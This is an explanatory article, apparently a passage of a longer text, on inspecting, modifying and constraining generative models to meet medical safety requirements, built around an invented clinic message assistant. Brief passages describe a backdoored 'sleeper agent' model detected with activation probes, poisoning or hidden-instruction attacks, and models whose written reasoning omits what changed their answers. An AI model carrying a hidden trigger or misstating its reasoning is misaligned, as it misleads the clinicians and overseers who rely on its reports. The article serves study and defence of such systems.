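# Inspecting, modifying and constraining generative models to meet safety requirements

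## What it means to inspect, modify and constrain a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material resembling the examples in its training data. The best-known kind is the large language model, which continues a piece of text. Hospitals have begun to use these models to write clinical notes and answer patients. In medicine, people expect evidence that a system behaves safely before they rely on it, and new evidence after any change. Whether a generative model can meet that expectation depends largely on what people can do to inspect it (look at what happens inside it), modify it (change how it computes) or constrain it (limit what goes in and what comes out).

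### A clinic's message assistant

Take a clinic that uses a large language model to read the messages patients send through its website and to draft replies, which a nurse or doctor edits and sends. This message assistant is an invented example, though products much like it exist. One morning a message arrives:

> Hello, could I get a refill of my metoprolol 50 mg? I'm down to the last few tablets. My chest has been a bit tight on the stairs since Sunday but I think that's just this cold. Thanks, Ruth

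Metoprolol is a heart and blood-pressure drug. Ruth wants tablets, and she mentions her chest in passing and explains it away.

The clinic sets four requirements for the assistant. The escalation requirement is that it must flag every emergency, so Ruth's message has to reach a nurse at once even though it looks like paperwork. The dose requirement is that no draft may state a dose outside the approved range, so a reply that changed 50 mg to 500 mg would violate it. The scope requirement is that the assistant must keep to its stated purpose, so it may draft a reply about the refill but may not decide whether Ruth has angina. The update requirement is that it must still meet the other three after any change, whether the clinic rewrites its instructions or the supplier replaces the model.

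Real inboxes contain such messages. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* reports that they range from refill requests to complex descriptions of symptoms. *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* (2018) analysed 70 message threads from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and found urgent matters in three, although the department tells patients not to use messaging for these. *Patient and Provider Attitudes Toward the Use of Patient Portals* cites an earlier study in which over 75% of patients used the service as intended, but some wrote in about chest pain.

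Clinicians already use AI to draft replies to patients, too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) counts 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. The live pilots ran mainly inside the software of Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six radiation oncologists judge replies that OpenAI's GPT-4 had drafted to 100 simulated questions from cancer patients. The physicians saw a risk of severe harm from the draft in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), and a risk of death in one. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about the urgency rather than the medicine. GPT-4 is an old model and its error rate is a poor guide to current ones, but a draft reply to Ruth's message could easily contain this kind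 of error. More recently, clinicians in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts for 51 messages and preferred those of two hospital-managed models to Epic's. The gap was widest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness, which the clinic's requirements are mostly about.

### From text to the next token

A language model operates on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. A routine called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and gives each a number. "Chest" is probably one token, while "metoprolol" more likely breaks into several fragments. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that such fragments can lack meaning of their own.

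The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of (in a large model) several thousand numbers. From here on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the model's layers change it by adding to it. Nearly all current language models build their layers to a design called the transformer. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, which come to this:

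h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ the stream as it leaves.

Attention moves information between positions. At every position, the layer computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the values to the stream in those proportions. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in models that generate text, a mask hides later tokens, so each position draws only on itself and the tokens before it. For example, attention at "tight" can bring in information from "chest".

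The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a simple non-linear function (setting negative entries to zero, in the original design) and compresses the result. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information, and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts. Each component only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vectors plus the outputs of the components so far. Researchers can therefore examine what a single component contributed, and much of the work on inspection relies on this.

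After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the draft to Ruth has reached "Please call" and only three continuations are possible: "us" with a score of 2, "911" with 1 and "back" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%, so a lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Operators can trim the list before the draw, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the usual ways of doing so. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen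 total. A total of 90% would keep "us" and "911" here and remove "back".

The new token is added to the text, and the procedure repeats until the draft is complete. Each sampled token narrows the likely choices for later ones. Given the same message, the same model could begin a reply with "Please call us", which will probably become a scheduling note, or with "Please call 911", which will probably become a warning.

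### Weights, activations and the product

The weights are the numbers inside those multiplications. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every patient until somebody changes them. Among the large models that Sha and colleagues list, the smallest version of Llama 3 has 8 billion weights and GLM-5 has 744 billion. Activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes one particular input, such as the residual stream at "tight" in Ruth's message. They last only moments, and operators rarely store them.

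Developers usually build medical language models by adapting a foundation model with medical text and examples. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, and it often belongs to another company.

Besides the model, the product the clinic buys includes standing instructions (the system prompt), documents that the software retrieves and adds to the input, filters, and the screen on which the nurse sees the draft. If a draft gives Ruth the wrong dose, the fault may lie in the model's weights, but an outdated dose table among the retrieved documents would produce the same sentence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through a similar case in which a financial adviser's assistant begins to recommend a fraudulent product. The cause could be a poisoned training set, a corrupted document, a hidden instruction or a model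 update.

A generative model that drafts radiology reports typically has an extra network that turns the scan into vectors, which enter a language model alongside the token vectors. The rest of the process is the same as above. Sha and colleagues name MedGemma and Hulu-Med as medical models that combine text and images. Most image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. These models have weights and activations like any neural network, but they do not generate text token by token, so methods that block tokens do not work on them.

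### Where each operation acts, and the access it needs

Inspecting a model means reading its weights or activations without changing them. Modifying it means changing either one. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and model editing (a calculated change to one fact) alter the weights, while steering alters only the activations during a run. Constraining limits what enters or leaves the model, for instance with a filter, a rule that forbids certain tokens, or a handover to a person, and changes neither weights nor activations. Ordinary testing, in which someone sends messages and reads the replies, is separate from all three, but each needs it to show whether it worked.

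The clinic's level of access determines which operations it can perform. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels, a scheme taken from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The table applies these levels to the message assistant. Gradients, in the last row, measure how the output would change if a weight or activation changed slightly.

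| Access | What the holder can reach | What the clinic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Text in, text out | Test on sample messages, write instructions, filter messages and drafts |
| Grey-box | Also token probabilities, some activations, control of sampling, fine-tuning on its own data | Measure how unsure the model is, block tokens, train it on past replies |
| White-box | Also all activations, gradients and weights | Trace computations, steer, edit single facts |

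Sources label levels of access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with training data, source code and documentation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for an organisation that has the prompts, retrieved documents and logs but no access to the model's internals. They consider this the most common position in practice, and it is probably the clinic's position too. Since the labels vary, a clinic would do better to ask its supplier for specific items, such as token probabilities, than for a level of access.

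Suppliers have reasons to refuse deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out a model's size and architecture from token probabilities alone, and that gradients make reverse engineering easier still. A clinic can avoid negotiating for access by running an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, on its own machines. This gives the clinic white-box access but also makes it responsible for upkeep.

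### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

Engineers who assure conventional medical software write down what it must do, trace each requirement to a part of the program, and test that part. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) argues that the safety standards for health software in Britain's National Health Service assume software of this kind, which always gives the same output for the same input. The paper is a conceptual proposal by a single researcher, but the message assistant clearly does not fit that assumption.

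A tester can try every input to a refill form with a drop-down menu, but not every message Ruth might write. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) started from 610,000 portal messages sent at one US hospital over nearly five years, and even a collection that large would not contain the next message a patient sends. Test sets also tend to have fewer unclear cases than real inboxes. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), a benchmark for sorting messages by urgency, filtered its test data down to pairs in which the clinician's response made clear which patient was more urgent. That filter might exclude a refill request with a remark about the stairs.

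The same message can also produce different drafts. An operator can set the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token, but *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) says that even then the output is fixed only "theoretically". *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities shifted when the same prompts were run on different processors and in batches of different sizes. The shifts were negligible for probabilities near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes the 24% for "911", and they were large enough to change the text when the temperature is above zero. Suppliers also sometimes update a model without telling customers, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn, and earlier test results then describe a model that is no longer running.

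The hardest problem, though, is that nobody wrote down what the model does. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training objective, and training finds the weights, so an engineer has no line of code for chest pain to compare with the escalation requirement. Two assistants may therefore pass the same test for different reasons. One might respond to descriptions of heart trouble and the other to the word "pain", which occurred in every emergency in the test set. The second may fail Ruth, who does not use that word. An engineer cannot distinguish these assistants by their test results but perhaps could by inspecting them, which is the main argument for attempting inspection. Barez and colleagues make that argument, yet they also call the assumption that understanding a model's workings makes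 it safer "largely untested".

### Counting the errors

Any claim about the escalation requirement needs a measure of error. Suppose the assistant gives each of ten messages an urgency score between 0 and 1. Four are emergencies, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Ruth's message is the one that scores 0.30. The six harmless messages score 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The clinic flags every message that scores 0.5 or above.

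Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the assistant flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it leaves unflagged, here five of six, or 83%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.3, the assistant also flags Ruth's emergency and sensitivity rises to 100%, but it now flags two harmless messages instead of one, so specificity falls to 67%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random emergency scores above a random harmless message. It does not depend on a threshold. Four emergencies and six harmless messages make 24 pairs. The two highest-scoring emergencies each score above all six harmless messages, the third scores above five and Ruth's scores above four, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Although 0.875 is fairly high, a threshold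 of 0.5 still misses Ruth's emergency and leaves her waiting for her tablets.

Emergencies are also much rarer in a real inbox than in this set of ten messages, where four are emergencies. At the Veterans Affairs rate of three urgent threads in 70, the lower threshold would flag all three and about 22 of the other 67, so only about one flag in eight would be an emergency. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than one emergency in a hundred, the clinic would have to test it on about 300 emergencies without a single miss. At the same rate, it would need to collect about 7,000 threads to get that many.

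## What the safety rules ask for

By testing on 7,000 threads, the clinic could find out how often its assistant misses an emergency, but a regulator may want to know more. Safety rules can make demands about a system's behaviour (what it outputs for a given input), its internals (how it computes the output), or process (how the people responsible look for hazards, keep records and respond to failures). The clinic can meet a demand about behaviour by testing, but a demand about internals would require some form of inspection. In medicine, demands about internals are few and loosely worded.

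### The FDA's discussion paper

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA states that the paper sets no expectations about the evidence companies must submit. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Specialists disagree about this. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, while those for control afterwards may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the approach would "almost certainly" need changes to the statute.

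The proposal for judging risk has two axes. One is independence of action, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives its four positions:

- information that directs nobody, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble
- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
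- fully autonomous action

The other axis is the harm from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat may act as independently as software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, but the FDA would rate the stroke software as riskier. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) gives two of the FDA paper's examples from the informational end, where advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high.

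The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. For tools that escalate cases, the agency is considering both missed escalations and needless ones, because false alarms also burden patients and hospitals and reduce trust.

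### The message assistant on the two axes

The clinic would first have to settle whether its assistant is a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper gives no help with this. Hall Render lists patient outreach and clinical documentation among the uses that may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, so an assistant that only drafted refill replies might well fall outside it, but one that picks out emergencies probably would not.

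US law also excludes some software that supports clinicians. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that one consideration is whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A nurse who sees a flag beside Ruth's message can read the message and judge for herself, but she has no recommendation to review if there is no flag.

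If the assistant does count as a device, its drafting function belongs somewhere between directing information and supervised action, because a draft that tells Ruth to call 911 directs action, but a nurse edits and sends it. If the clinic let drafts go out unread, the same model would move to the autonomous end. On the consequence axis, errors range from a clumsy sentence about a refill, which does little harm, to a tenfold overdose of metoprolol or a missed heart problem, which could kill.

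The escalation function is harder to place. In principle a nurse supervises it, because a nurse will eventually open every message. But if the assistant doesn't flag Ruth's message, it joins the refill queue, and nobody checks the assistant's decision until a nurse opens the message, perhaps two days later. The assistant is then acting almost alone in the cases where delay is dangerous. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in a letter to the FDA, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), that the consequence axis should reflect the actual route from output to clinical action, including any human reviewer and the urgency of the case. By that standard, the assistant's risk depends partly on how fast the clinic clears its inbox, which no test of the model would measure.

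### The ten benchmarking elements

The FDA borrows from the way medicine assesses physicians to evaluate devices before sale. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning rather than every case she may meet, and senior colleagues then watch her practise. For a device, the counterparts would be benchmarking (large-scale testing without patients) and clinical confirmation. The FDA would test the finished product as the clinic will use it, including its instructions, retrieved documents and filters, which could also catch problems such as an outdated dose table.

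Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, and a developer would choose the ones that suit the device's use and risk. The right-hand column shows how the elements apply to the message assistant.

| Element | What the tests would probe | A possible test for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation, false reassurance, escalating too little or too much | Chest tightness inside a refill request |
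| Staying in scope | Adversarial prompts, drift over a long conversation, refusing too much | A patient who presses for a diagnosis |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Symptoms that fit both a cold and angina |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions | A refill that clashes with a new prescription |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early | A draft that asks when the tightness comes on |
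| Quantitative analysis | Dosing by weight and kidney function, units, implausible values | 500 mg where the record has 50 mg |
| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, users' over-reliance | A warning that Ruth can follow |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of input | Ruth's message reworded twenty ways |
| Subgroup performance | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | The same symptoms in non-standard English |
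| Agentic competence | Planning, noticing tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible steps | None, unless the assistant can order refills itself |

All ten concern behaviour. A tester could examine most of them using only the model's text inputs and outputs, although token probabilities would help with calibration. The paper comes closest to addressing internals when it suggests that a foundation model's supplier could voluntarily file a confidential description of the architecture and training data with the FDA.

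Developers would set their scoring rules and pass marks in advance, and the people who judge the outputs would have to be independent of both the developer and the model's supplier. The FDA would apply the same standard of independence to a language model used as a judge. It also warns that public test sets may have leaked into training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients.

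According to Lenz, pass marks should come from a device's design requirements, which have to be written before any of this begins, but the paper does not explain how a developer should write them for a product whose output varies. The clinic's own escalation requirement, "flag every emergency", has this problem. No finite test can confirm that the product does this, so somebody has to choose a tolerable rate of misses.

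### Five forms of clinical confirmation

A device may pass its benchmarks and still do badly in a working clinic, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm its performance, which Innolitics puts in rising order of rigour and patient exposure. Retrospective evaluation would run the assistant on messages the clinic has already handled. In shadow deployment, it would process live messages with its output hidden from everyone giving care. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors, who could write in as Ruth and answer follow-up questions. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing its origin. A prospective study, perhaps a randomised trial, would let the assistant affect care and record what happened to patients. The FDA does not think every device would need such a study.

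Shadow deployment suits the escalation requirement well because it tests the model on emergencies at their natural rate and in patients' own words, without putting anyone at additional risk. It is slow, however, because testers have to wait for emergencies to occur.

A free-text reply often has no single correct version, so the paper suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice would matter to the clinic because a median nurse presumably misses some emergencies too, so an assistant could match one and still violate the escalation requirement.

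The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples of real messages and drafts, and checks for gradual decline. Innolitics, a consultancy that builds and documents such devices for their makers, strongly favours this exchange because a study before sale covers one version of the model in one population. That is true, but monitoring finds a missed emergency only after a patient has waited, and a small random sample may not contain one. Lenz notes that the agency's guidance already allows a similar exchange for other devices but that, in her firm's experience, the agency has been reluctant to make it.

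### Responses to the paper

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It fears that abrupt boundaries would lead manufacturers to design around the categories. It also opposes presuming that tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals. The FDA is considering that presumption because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer.

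The Chamber would replace general "competency" with tests of defined tasks, such as recognising when to escalate. This would be an improvement for the clinic, because a high overall score could hide poor results on messages like Ruth's. Covington notes that the paper also fails to specify how much testing each region of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

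Healthcare providers are more concerned with liability. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The American Medical Association took a more graduated position on 13 October in a nonbinding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under such a rule, a clinic with only black-box access would be accountable for its staffing and its inbox, and the supplier would be accountable for much of the rest.

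The FDA has not yet issued formal policy on generative AI-enabled medical devices, but its digital health director, Rick Abramson, has named "formal policy guidance" as the goal, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington expects this could take months or years. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, and is taking comments until 1 December. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, the bill would specify which health AI products the FDA regulates and let the agency review software changes on a rolling basis.

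### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, though these duties do not apply yet. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act also lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the supplier sold the message assistant in Europe, either date might apply.

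Article 9 regulates process by requiring the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use, identify foreseeable risks (including those from foreseeable misuse), reduce them, and test the product against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 regulates behaviour by requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no figure. Article 14, on human oversight, is also mainly about process. People must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

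Article 13 comes closest to addressing a model's internals. It requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer, here the clinic, to interpret the output and use it properly. The supplier could argue that good documentation is enough, since most of what the article lists is documentation of the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it fails. A stricter reader could reply that a nurse cannot interpret a missing flag without knowing what the assistant responds to. The instructions must also describe any technical means of explaining the output, but only "where applicable", so the supplier could argue that this requirement doesn't apply.

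### Hazard analysis and the NHS standards

Medical device makers generally manage risk using ISO 14971, an international standard. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. The maker states the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, identifies the sequences of events through which each could hurt someone, and estimates the risk from the probability and severity of harm. It then compares each risk with criteria it has already set, reduces the risks that don't meet them, evaluates the remaining risk, and continues collecting information after the device is sold.

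Engineers often split the probability of harm in two:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose the message assistant misses 5% of emergencies. At the Veterans Affairs rate of three urgent threads in 70, P₁ is about one in 470 threads. If one missed emergency in 50 ends in serious harm, P₁ × P₂ is about one in 23,000 threads, or roughly one patient a year at a clinic that handles 450 threads a week. The 5% and the one in 50 are invented, and a real clinic would find the second harder to estimate.

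The standard ranks three ways to reduce a risk: a safer design, then protective measures, then information for users. The clinic could make the design safer by having a nurse read every message within the hour, whether or not the assistant flags it. As a protective measure, it could add a fixed rule that flags any message containing the word "chest". It could also tell patients not to report emergencies through the website, but this is the weakest measure and did not stop every patient at Veterans Affairs from doing so.

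ISO 14971 regulates the process of managing risk, but it lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable and does not require anyone to know how the software reaches its output. P₁, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, has long been difficult to estimate for software. The 2006 edition of the medical software standard IEC 62304 required developers to assume that a software failure would occur with a probability of 100%. Testers can measure a language model's error rates, but those rates apply only to messages like the ones tested.

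Lenz compares the FDA's axes with ISO 14971, matching independence to probability and consequence to severity. Independence corresponds only loosely to probability. Less oversight makes an error more likely to reach a patient, but the independence axis doesn't measure how often the device errs.

England's National Health Service applies similar reasoning through two standards. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys it. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician with suitable training. They must also keep a log of each hazard with its causes and controls, and write a safety case report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinic under DCB0160 could not simply adopt the supplier's documents, because it has hazards of its own, such as a two-day refill queue. These requirements are again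 about process. Gigiu's complaint that they assume predictable software is about how well that process works on a model.

### A numerical target from aviation

Unlike these medical rules, aviation rules specify how often a system may fail. In the United States and Europe, a failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. No single fault may be enough to cause such a failure.

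Regulators derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure from past accident rates. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided 10⁻⁷ by 100.

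The clinic could derive a target the same way. It would start from the rate at which its nurses now miss emergencies, decide what share of that rate the assistant may account for, and divide that share among the ways the assistant can fail. This would at least replace "every" with a number that someone has to justify.

Aviation regulators do not apply the billion-hour figure to software by itself, however, because software faults are design mistakes and do not occur at rates engineers can estimate, as wear in parts does. The software standard DO-178C instead sets a level of rigour according to the worst consequence of a failure. At the higher levels, engineers must trace requirements down to the source code and show that their tests exercised its structure. These requirements do concern the software's internals, and a language model could hardly meet them, because its weights contain no such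 code to trace.

### Whether anyone must understand the model

Researchers disagree about whether medicine should require more information about models' internals than it does. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants people to use models whose workings they can follow, such as a short list of rules. She objects to the common practice of using an opaque model and adding a second method to explain it. She argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and make the original unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

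Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. On data from a Florida county, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. She proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs equally well.

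Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, share her distrust of explanations but recommend thorough validation in their place for decisions about individual patients. Heat maps, for example, colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model. A map may highlight a patch of lung without showing whether the model responded to the cloudiness there, the edge of the heart or some detail no radiologist would care about. Doctors tend to assume that it was whatever they would have looked at themselves. The paper still considers explanation methods useful for developers who are debugging or auditing a model.

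London (2019), a philosopher, defends a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Theories of mechanism in medicine have often turned out wrong, so London gives them less weight than careful evidence that an intervention works. He recommends that developers validate a system for a specific task and restrict it to that task.

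The comparison with drugs is good, but it favours the message assistant less than it might seem. Aspirin stays the same molecule from year to year, while the supplier may replace the assistant's model next month. Drugs are also approved for a small number of uses, but patients may write to the assistant about anything.

The best argument for inspecting a model's workings comes from an older case. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues describe models that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models rated patients with asthma as low-risk because those patients had died less often in the records, but this was because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction, yet a hospital that followed it and sent these patients home would have endangered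 them. The researchers could see and correct this pattern because they had a model they could read. A prospective trial would probably have exposed it too, but only by putting patients at risk.

Rudin's rule is harder to apply to language models because it depends on having an interpretable alternative, and nobody has one that can draft a reply to Ruth. The rule could still apply to part of the product. Escalation is a yes-or-no decision, so the clinic could compare the language model with a short list of rules and use the list if it did as well. It might not, given how indirectly patients describe symptoms, but the comparison would take little work.

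A language model can also explain itself in words. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), Singh, Caruana and colleagues think this could convey far more complex patterns than older methods could, but they warn that models invent explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, gives some idea of how often. The researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, and current ones may do better or worse. Either way, if the assistant tells the nurse that it left Ruth's message unflagged "because this is a refill request", the clinic should test that explanation like any other output.

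Methods that read activations directly do not depend on the model's own account, so they might catch a fault like the asthma pattern before a patient is harmed. The objection from Ghassemi and her co-authors still applies to them. If a researcher finds a signal inside the assistant and labels it "chest pain", someone still has to check what else activates it, and whether it responds to a patient who writes only that her chest is "a bit tight".

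## Reading concepts from a model's activations

A researcher looking for such a signal has to start from unlabelled numbers. As the assistant processes Ruth's message, it computes a residual-stream vector of several thousand numbers at every token and layer. Researchers interpret these vectors in three main ways. A probe gives a score for one concept chosen beforehand, a sparse autoencoder gives a list of active features, and a verbaliser gives words or sentences. All three need access to activations, so a clinic that rents its model would depend on the supplier for any reading.

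### Probes

To build a probe for the escalation requirement, the clinic would collect past messages that nurses had labelled as emergencies or as harmless, run each one through the assistant, and save the vector h at one chosen layer. A message has many tokens, so the clinic would average their vectors or keep only the last one. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

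Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the message is an emergency. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the labelled emergencies and low for the other messages, without changing the assistant's own weights. If w · h + b is 1.2 for Ruth's message, p is 77%.

The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. A cruder method finds a direction without training, by subtracting the average vector of the harmless messages from the average vector of the emergencies. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used this method on a "sleeper agent", a model that misbehaves only when a trigger appears in the prompt. They computed the direction from short dialogues in which the assistant answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous,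 with no examples of the misbehaviour. The direction still separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have worked, so a concept as diffuse as urgency may be harder to find.

High accuracy can mislead, because a classifier trained on vectors of several thousand numbers can easily memorise its examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the researcher replaces the true labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe again. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the true labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that reaches 92% on true labels and 55% on random ones has a selectivity of 37 points. If it reached 88% on random labels, the 92% would show very little about the assistant.

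Control tasks detect memorising, but not reliance on a coincidental pattern in the training data. A probe could rely on the word "pain" and still have high selectivity if that word went with the label in the training messages. The clinic would have to test the probe on emergencies without the word, such as Ruth's, and on harmless messages with it, such as a note that a patient's knee pain has gone.

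A small neural network can also serve as a probe and may find patterns that logistic regression misses, but it may compute the answer itself from unrelated traces in h. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues in which a complex enough mapping made even an untrained network appear to follow a given algorithm. They recommend using the simplest probe that works.

### Present or used

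Even a simple and selective probe shows only that the activations contain information about urgency. Later layers may never use that information. For example, the probe could score Ruth's message at 95% for urgency while the assistant drafts a cheerful note about her tablets.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by removing it, a method called amnesic probing. They replace h with

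h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

which subtracts the part of h that lies along the probe's direction. Afterwards w · h̃ is zero, so the probe gives every message the same score. The model then continues from h̃. If the assistant now flags fewer emergencies, it was probably using something along w. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in a second place. Removal can also damage neighbouring information, and then a fall in the number of flags would have another explanation. Activation patching works the other way round. The researcher takes the part along w from an emergency, inserts it while the model processes a harmless message, and checks whether the output shifts towards a flag.

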